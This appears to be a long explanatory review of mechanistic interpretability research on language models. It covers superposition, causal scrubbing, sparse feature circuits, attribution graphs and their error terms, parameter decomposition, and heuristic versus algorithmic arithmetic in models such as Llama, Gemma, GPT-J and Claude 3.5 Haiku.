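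Most neurons in language models seem to respond to more than one feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label GPT-2's neurons automatically, in which GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Such neurons alone don't prove superposition, because a network with no more features than neurons might still represent its features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. A change of coordinates would then separate the features without interference.

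A shared neuron can still be a good unit for a narrow task if the other features that use it rarely appear in the task's data. This may be why the neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama were so compact.

Using learned features as the units doesn't remove the problem entirely. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features by steering, or changing a feature's strength. Steering one feature generally affected many concepts, even though different features affected separate subspaces of the activations.

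### Resampling the interference

Redwood Research used the two-feature network to show how causal scrubbing can handle shared neurons:

1. Expand the neuron's output into the two single-feature terms and the interference term, which leaves the output unchanged.
2. Propose that the single-feature terms explain the network's performance, and that nothing about the interference needs explaining.
3. Compute the first term from an input with the same x₁ and the second from an input with the same x₂. Take the interference from an unrelated input.

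In the example, the error stays at 3.92. The mistakes now fall on different inputs, but they are as large and as frequent as before, so the unexplained remainder is zero. Redwood considers this the right result, because the network does represent both features on one neuron, despite the random error this causes.

The test gives a different result if another component subtracts half of the interference. In the intact network, the remaining half adds 0.96 to the error, since halving an error quarters its square. If the test draws the interference and the correction from different inputs, they no longer match, and together they add 4.80. The difference of 3.84 shows that the hypothesis has left out a mechanism. The loss would also change if the two features were related and the network used the interference to exploit that relationship.

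The approach takes a lot of computation, because the rewritten network has to be as large as one with separate components for every feature. It also tests a proposed set of features but doesn't help find them. The loss stays exactly the same in the example only because it is squared error, to which an unrelated error adds the same amount wherever it occurs. In a language model, an error in one token's logit affects the loss more where that token is plausible. Moving interference to other texts could therefore change the loss even if nothing compensates for the interference.

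### When errors are correlated

Redwood also describes how the same construction can make a network look better than it is. The interference, 2cd·x₁x₂, can be written as two equal terms, cd·x₁x₂ + cd·x₁x₂. If each has variance s², their sum has variance 4s², because it is twice either term. If the test draws the two terms from different inputs, their errors partly cancel and the variance is only 2s².

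In the example, this halves the interference's contribution from 3.84 to 1.92, and the error falls from 3.92 to 2.00. Measured against the constant guess, the hypothesis recovers 101% of the loss. It could omit a mechanism that lowers the error by 1.92 and still appear to recover all of the loss. Splitting the interference into 100 equal terms would reduce its contribution to 0.04.

Compensation causes the opposite error because separate sampling removes the covariance between terms. The variance of a sum of two terms is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance.

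| Relation between two error terms of variance s² | Variance in the intact network | Variance when sampled separately |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4s² | 2s² |
| Unrelated | 2s² | 2s² |
| Exactly opposite | 0 | 2s² |

By default, causal scrubbing takes all the unimportant inputs to a node from the same example. This prevents the problem in this small case because both halves feed the same sum. It does not prevent the problem if correlated errors pass through different components that the hypothesis samples separately. In a deep network, interference between the same two features could reach the output by many routes.

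### Interference weights

Sharing also affects the connections between features. Multiplying the weight matrices along a path from one feature to another gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of the first on the second. If 100 features pass through a 20-dimensional space, their vectors can't all be perpendicular. If each vector has length 1, the root mean square overlap between different features is at least 0.2. Each overlap can create a virtual weight between unrelated features.

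In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks with these dimensions to reproduce their inputs, so each feature should ideally connect only to itself. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the useful weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights looked independent. Comparing copies could therefore help identify interference, though less easily after further training, when the interference became more structured. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size.

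Different language models may have similar patterns of interference. *Signal in the Noise* identifies pairs of unrelated features that interfere in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. Interventions based on patterns common to both models also transferred to other models, so at least some interference is not specific to one training run.

### 331 million weights in a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The Anthropic researchers chose a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so that each path from input to output was a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from 4,096 learned features, and kept the transcoder's error as a separate term. The resulting model had about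 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, over 100 times the original model's parameter count.

They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to one token's logit,

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²·p(1 − p)

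where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives the token. All else equal, a weight towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 must be about 145 times larger than one towards a token with a probability of 0.3 to be equally effective. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but it rarely has much effect because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to outweigh it. The weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E"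 second.

Weight size is a good guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text, because the largest weights lead to sensible continuations. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic script, and some harmful weights remain near the top even when the weights are ranked by effectiveness.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The trained model improves on a uniform guess by 4.94 nats, which is the basis for the last column of the table.

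| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the model's improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 (under 0.1) | 1.4% |

The remaining 15% of the weights still outnumber the original model's parameters by 17 to 1. Performance was much worse with 99% removed, which leaves about as many weights as the original model had parameters.

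Many of the remaining weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and the share was still tens of percent when the researchers counted only statistically reliable cases. That implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model. But the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% supply 99%, which resembles the long tail of small contributions in larger circuits. These estimates assume that the weights' separate effects can be added together.

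The high count may also depend on the choice of units. The same model can have many important connections in one set of coordinates and few in another. For instance, the model may sort tokens by language or part of speech and apply a simple rule to each group. Those rules would look like thousands of separate connections between individual tokens. Several transcoder features were mixed, and the four attention heads probably were too, so the researchers doubt that a better score would shrink the description much without better units. The model was also still improving when training stopped, which may matter because the toy networks' interference changed with further training.

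Two of the paper's examples suggest that Redwood's test would leave some loss unexplained even in this small model. In the first, other paths suppress "utions" after "IN", but they might not if a test moved that weight's contribution to another text. In the second, a feature that responds to line breaks receives position information both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel.

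The paper's fit implies that drawing these two inputs from different texts would make the variance of their sum about 20 times larger. A hypothesis that left out the cancellation would therefore fail the test.

### Are sparse features the network's own variables?

Everything so far assumes that the features are variables the network uses. Lucius Bushnaq, who later helped develop an alternative, disputed that assumption in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw an animal from those numbers.

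A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers, which draw an animal from fifty numbers, might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But those layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. Given the right numbers, they could draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none. Bushnaq argued that such features can reflect which combinations are common in the data, while the network computes with a few variables that combine freely.

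If a hypothesis treats "giraffe" as the variable, a test could swap activations between any two giraffes. The swap would mix up their sizes and tail lengths, making the drawings worse and leaving some of the loss unexplained. Adding a "fat giraffe" feature would reduce the loss, but the list of features would keep growing without ever describing how the network draws.

The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model differs from the animal network because it handles a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. Separate variables for every task would need far more dimensions than the model has, so it reuses the same dimensions in different contexts. Even if the variables within each task combine freely, they are inactive most of the time. An autoencoder with limited capacity might also learn fifty reusable animal features rather than a thousand specific ones, because it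 has to cover the other tasks too.

Sam Marks and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M's MLPs before and after randomising the model's weights. If good features came from the data alone, they should have survived the randomisation. With random weights, the most interesting features responded to single tokens, and most of the others activated on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. The features therefore depend on what the network has learned, but this doesn't fully answer Bushnaq, because his animal network is also trained and an autoencoder could still find giraffe features in it.

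### Splitting up the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's parts in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. One component can span several neurons or layers, so the method doesn't depend on neurons being the right units.

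The first version required too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical one. It divides each weight matrix into simple pieces and trains a small auxiliary network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method sets each piece's strength at random between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. Removing all or part of a piece with zero importance should therefore leave the output unchanged.

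In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied this method to a two-layer toy model of induction and recovered the expected two-step circuit with 16 pieces. Keeping only the important pieces barely changed the output (KL divergence of about 0.0001) but changed the first layer's attention pattern much more (divergence of 0.385), so the small change in output did not mean that the internal computation was the same.

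They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the weights made the correct sport less likely and had little effect on unrelated examples. This is evidence that the pieces are specific, but two sentences give little evidence of how much of the whole model such pieces could explain.

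*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the approach to every layer of a small language model, including attention. The new method searches for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces instead of relying only on random ones, which makes it harder for errors to cancel and go unnoticed. The paper described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for larger models, but results from a small model can't confirm that prediction.

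Sharing also causes problems for parameter decomposition. Olah and colleagues question whether the weights of a compressed network are always a sum of separate parts. If two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Summing a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single component, but that is less natural when features only partly share their weights. Turner and colleagues also expect the pieces of a decomposition to interfere with each other, because they still communicate through the same residual stream.

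In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the paper's method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. Bushnaq's animal network might be an example, since it would use its size, furriness and tail-length circuits for almost every drawing.

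## The error left when circuits are built from learned features

If shared neurons caused most of the unexplained remainder, circuits built from learned features should leave much less of it. This seemed to be confirmed by an early comparison in which about 500 units explained as much of a behaviour as 50,000 neurons. But a feature dictionary never reproduces the network's activations exactly. Researchers usually keep the difference in the circuit as an error term that nobody can interpret, so some of the remainder has moved into these terms. Later work also found neuron circuits about as small as the feature circuits, at least for one grammatical task.

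### How the error term keeps the output exact

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a learned direction for one feature, the matching f is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. Most f values are zero on any given token. An autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point. A transcoder's features predict an MLP's output from its input, so they describe a step of the computation.

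The error is the difference between the network's original activation and its reconstruction from the learned features. If the activation is (3.0, 4.0) and the reconstruction is (2.8, 4.1), the error is (0.2, −0.1). Adding the error to the reconstruction restores the original activation, so the network's output stays the same. A circuit can then contain both features, which researchers can try to label, and error nodes, which represent these differences and which they can't label. The circuit's score depends heavily on whether the error nodes stay in place when researchers ablate everything else.

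### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this approach on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to prefer "does" to "do". The researchers used autoencoders for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and found circuits as follows:

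1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Treat every feature and every error term at each token position as a node. Use gradients to estimate how much the preference for the right verb would change if that node took its value from the other sentence.
3. Keep the nodes whose average estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Set all other nodes to their averages and measure faithfulness on new sentences.

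They scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words, and the new sentences used different words.

Feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and circuits with about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. Ablating a few feature nodes also eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error terms left in place, so the error terms could not produce the behaviour alone. Eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

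Marks and colleagues warned that the comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because an error node is much larger than a neuron. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a feature node is one number and an error node is a vector of 2,304 numbers. If only 20 of the 500 nodes were error nodes of this kind, they would hold about 46,000 numbers, nearly as many as the 50,000 neurons in the comparison.

The researchers therefore removed the error nodes and measured faithfulness again. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Information can go around an attention or MLP layer, but everything that moves from one layer to the next passes through the residual stream. All later layers lose whatever the autoencoder misses there, and the next autoencoder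 loses more.

The circuits that the researchers inspected in detail also had low faithfulness. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they annotated circuits of 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. These circuits gave a readable account of how the models track the subject's number across a clause, but left about four-fifths of the performance unexplained.

### Neurons at a better point in the layer

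Marks and colleagues counted each coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of an MLP layer's output. In the Llama experiments described earlier, circuits built from those output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the layer's internal neurons. The 100-fold gap in Gemma may therefore have come more from where the researchers looked for neurons than from features sharing neurons.

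*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reported those experiments, also compared the internal neurons with learned features. With the same gradient method as before, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits. They were about as small as feature circuits with a second method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating the gradients. In this comparison, the feature circuits could include error nodes, which the neuron circuits did not have.

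The result counts against the prediction, because neurons that supposedly mix features worked as well as a dictionary trained to separate them. But it covers only one narrow task, where features sharing neurons may do little harm. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describes earlier work that found small sets of neurons for arithmetic.

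### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made the most extensive use of dictionaries so far, replacing all of a model's MLP layers at once. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a lightweight production model at the time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

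The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

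A 50% match is too low for studying the original model, so the researchers build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They add the missing error at every layer and token position, and hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly. With these values frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph of how strongly each node affects the others. Error nodes affect other nodes but receive no input themselves, so the graph can't trace an effect back past them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

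*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". To check the two-step path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

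The neuron study found the same kind of intermediate step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a dictionary. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one unsuccessful case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

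### What the graph scores measure

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that summarise how much of a graph consists of features. The completeness score, which differs from the completeness of a circuit, is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without reaching an error node.

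Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt, about telephone interviews with patent examiners, using 10 million features in each case:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores are far apart because a small loss at each step compounds along a path. If 80% of every node's input comes from non-error nodes, 64% of the influence remains traceable after two steps and 41% after four. On another example prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match is partly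 luck, but most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage here seems to come from its shorter paths.

Shorter paths may misrepresent the network. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges the chain into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides any interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features along the chain.

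Both scores measure influence within a linear approximation to the network, not a share of the loss. They use the absolute size of each effect, so two large contributions that cancel each other out both count in full. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the network would keep 61% of its performance without the error nodes.

Full graphs are too large to read, so researchers also prune them, and the influence of the pruned nodes then counts as error. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these completeness scores:

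| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to the default 55 loses 17 points, more than the 13 already missing at 236. So at the default setting, omitted small contributions account for at least as much of the gap as the dictionary's own errors do. The features left out of the pruned graph resemble the long tail of small contributions in circuits made of ordinary components.

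Better dictionaries raise the scores. Ameisen and colleagues found large but diminishing gains from adding features. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that a design that lets the number of active features vary between layers scored highest of four designs on both measures, averaged over 100 prompts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports replacement scores above 80% for GPT-2. But scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable, and GPT-2 is much smaller than Haiku.

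### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that the errors are more than unlearned features, which a larger dictionary would eventually capture. They studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map.

If the dictionary has no feature for legal jargon, for instance, the activation still contains that direction, so a linear map should be able to predict part of the missing feature. Across the autoencoders, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, and about half in a typical case. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variance in size explained.

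Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the linear map could predict a smaller share of the error. Suppose, for illustration, that an autoencoder fails to explain 20% of the variance in the activations, and the linear map can predict half of this error. If a larger autoencoder fails to explain 15% and the nonlinear part stays at 10%, the map can predict only a third of the error. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models, where the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed.

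The nonlinear part also looked different from a collection of missing features. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less accurately and found features that were less interpretable. Putting either part into the network raised the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both matter to the model.

These results suggest that some of the error would remain however large the dictionary became. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear part of the error, but it also makes circuits harder to read. Choosing the feature activations with a more careful search reduced the nonlinear part only slightly. Predicting the error from an earlier layer's reconstruction reduced it more, so an earlier dictionary evidently captures some of what a later one misses. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same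 tokens as smaller ones, which means that a prompt with large error nodes is likely to remain difficult.

The errors are probably not random noise either. Engels and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee's finding that autoencoder errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up studies, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The errors may therefore be no more harmful than other changes that resemble the network's own activity.

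### Why errors accumulate across layers

OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 replaced the activations at only one layer. When dictionaries replace every MLP, each one after the first receives input that earlier replacements have distorted. Its output is then wrong both because its reconstruction is imperfect and because its input has changed. The dictionaries were also trained on the original network's activations and may respond badly to distorted ones.

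Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of size 1. The total error is about 4 if the errors point in unrelated directions and 17 if they all point the same way. If they all point the same way and each layer also enlarges the errors it receives by 10%, the total is about 40. A real network might instead shrink some errors, as the compensation in later layers shows, so the total can't be predicted from the error at one layer.

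Adding error nodes stops error from accumulating only while the network runs unchanged on the original prompt. If a researcher alters a feature, the part of the network that the dictionary missed might respond, but the error nodes keep their old values. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but showed signs of predicting these effects slightly less well.

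The graphs still predict many effects over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. But switching features off was often not enough to change the model's answer, and researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that their features capture only part of the relevant mechanisms.

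### Attention, which the scores leave out

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a gap in the explanation that neither graph score measures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the answer, without showing why the model attended to it. Attending to that token is the main step in induction, so a graph could have almost no error nodes and still miss the mechanism.

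*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If the query and the key are both sums of features, their product is a sum over all pairs. In the example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads made Haiku predict common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

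They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, and they suspected that other heads were compensating. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

Accumulated error again determined the choice of dictionary. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing the attention layers with learned features, and separately tried adding autoencoders for the attention outputs. In both designs, so much error built up over successive layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer, which keep error from building up in this way. This design makes attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for a particular prompt.

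In a 2026 post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic has since applied the method to a head that copies loosely. For the rhyme between "dream" and "gleam", the attention score depended on a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, whereas exact copying would depend on matching tokens.

Training can also make attention simpler to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attention-related influence then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. This makes the attention part of a circuit smaller by changing the network, so the circuits in the original GPT-2 are no smaller than before.

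### Smaller circuits from a larger set of units

Anthropic's comparison with neurons is the best evidence here for the prediction, because it uses varied text instead of one grammatical task. Ameisen and colleagues set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero, which limited how many were active at once. Transcoders clearly beat these thresholded neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. But the threshold creates the neurons' reconstruction error, since the full set of neurons reproduces the MLP exactly. The result shows that learned features approximate the network better than neurons do when only a few units can be active, and sharing is a plausible reason.

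Features also have an advantage unrelated to sharing, because there are many more of them to choose from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses residual-stream autoencoders with 425,984 features across Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, or about seven per residual-stream dimension in each layer. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M in the sparse feature circuits work had 64 features per dimension. With so many specialised features available, a few are likely to fit any given task closely, even if the network doesn't use them as separate variables.

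Learned features have another advantage because they are trained to be sparse. In the Gemma experiment, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features changed between the two inputs of a pair, so more than 90% of the dictionary was excluded before the remaining features were ranked. The experiment also held the errors at their values on the original input, so any information about the input in those errors was available to every circuit, regardless of which features the circuit contained.

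The prediction holds only partly. Learned features greatly reduce the number of units needed to approximate a network on varied text, but their advantage over neurons disappeared on the agreement task once researchers chose the right neurons. When dictionaries replace many layers, much of the remainder reappears as error nodes, and larger dictionaries may never remove all of it. A fairer test of how much sharing contributes would remove the error nodes, allow the same number of active features as active neurons, and measure the loss on ordinary text. It would also control for dictionary size, for example with an equally large set of features that contains no learned information about how the network combines its neurons.

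## Many narrow heuristics instead of one algorithm

A hypothesis that describes a single algorithm will leave some loss unexplained if the network instead combines many heuristics, narrow rules that give useful answers on some inputs and contribute little elsewhere. A researcher could then find every important component and still fail to explain the behaviour, because no single procedure connects them.

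Having many narrow heuristics differs from having many components with small effects, because a single component might produce the whole answer on the few inputs where its rule applies.

### Three rules and the loss they leave

A hypothetical network chooses between ten possible answers using three rules, each carried by one component. The rules apply to separate groups that make up 70%, 20% and 5% of the inputs. Where a rule applies, the loss is 0.1 nats. On the remaining 5% of inputs, the network has no rule and guesses, with a loss of 2.3 nats. Its overall loss is 0.21 nats. The baseline in the table is a uniform guess.

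| Hypothesis | Remainder, 70% group | Remainder, 20% group | Remainder, 5% group | Remainder, no rule | Overall remainder | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 74% |
| Rule 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.65 | 21% |
| Rule 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 | 5% |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.11 | 95% |
| All three rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| One algorithm, all three components | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.70 | 0.39 | 81% |

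With rules 1 and 2, the hypothesis recovers 95% of the loss but explains nothing about the third group. This gap is visible only in the separate figures for each group.

In the last row, the researcher has found all three components but believes each one carries the answer on every input. Causal scrubbing then replaces each component's activation with its activation on another input that has the same answer. If that input belongs to a different group, the component may be inactive there. Assuming that answers are equally common in all groups and that one active component is enough, the network still gets the answer in 77% of runs. The swaps even help on inputs without a rule, because the replacement activations can come from inputs where the component is active.

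This mistaken hypothesis recovers more of the loss than the correct but incomplete account of rule 1. If the researcher treated the three components as one node, their activations would all come from a single other input, and the overall remainder would be zero. The test can reveal separate rules only if the hypothesis divides the network finely enough.

### Heuristic neurons in arithmetic

Arithmetic has become the main test of this account in language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered all four basic operations, with operands up to 300 and single-token answers.

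In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, based on the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit. Within those MLPs, the 200 most important neurons per layer (about 1.5%), chosen separately for each operation, were enough for high faithfulness.

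They plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found recognisable patterns:

- **Ranges.** One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.
- **Remainders.** Another responds to additions in which an operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit patterns.** A neuron may respond to results with a 5 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands.** In subtraction, such a neuron promotes the answer 0.
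- **Several unrelated results.** Some division neurons promote a set of two to four answers.

Many neurons that respond to both operands promote matching answers directly. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest. Neurons that respond to only one operand often supply information to later layers instead.

To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers listed all the prompts that fit a heuristic, then listed the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the correct answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

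Two ablation experiments tested whether the neurons' heuristic types mattered to the model's answers. In one, the researchers set all neurons of a single heuristic type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. Several heuristics support each answer, so removing one would not be expected to reduce accuracy to zero. Some neurons also respond to only some of the prompts that fit their heuristic.

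In the other experiment, they ablated the neurons whose heuristics should apply to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested, so heuristics seem to have been the main mechanism from early in training.

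These experiments show that the neurons matter on roughly the inputs one would expect. They don't show that the rules explain 96% of the behaviour, because the faithfulness test kept the neurons' real activations. A neuron that matches a rule on 60% of the relevant prompts may do something different but essential on the rest. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts.

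Counting the heuristics that apply to a prompt is not enough to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. In a sample of 50 prompts the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found evidence for a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models seemed to represent each number a by its size and its position on four circles:

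a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point. Combining the circles with a straight line that represents a number's size gives a generalised helix. The researchers fitted this nine-part description to GPT-J's activations at the first number, then put the fitted values into a run with a different first number. The table gives the largest resulting increase in the correct answer's logit at any layer.

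| Activations restored | Increase in logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activations | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than the nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, so it probably captures structure that the model uses. But it did worse on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the model may also represent numbers in other ways that matter more for those tasks.

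The proposed method for addition, called the Clock algorithm, has four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the final position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for the possible answers.

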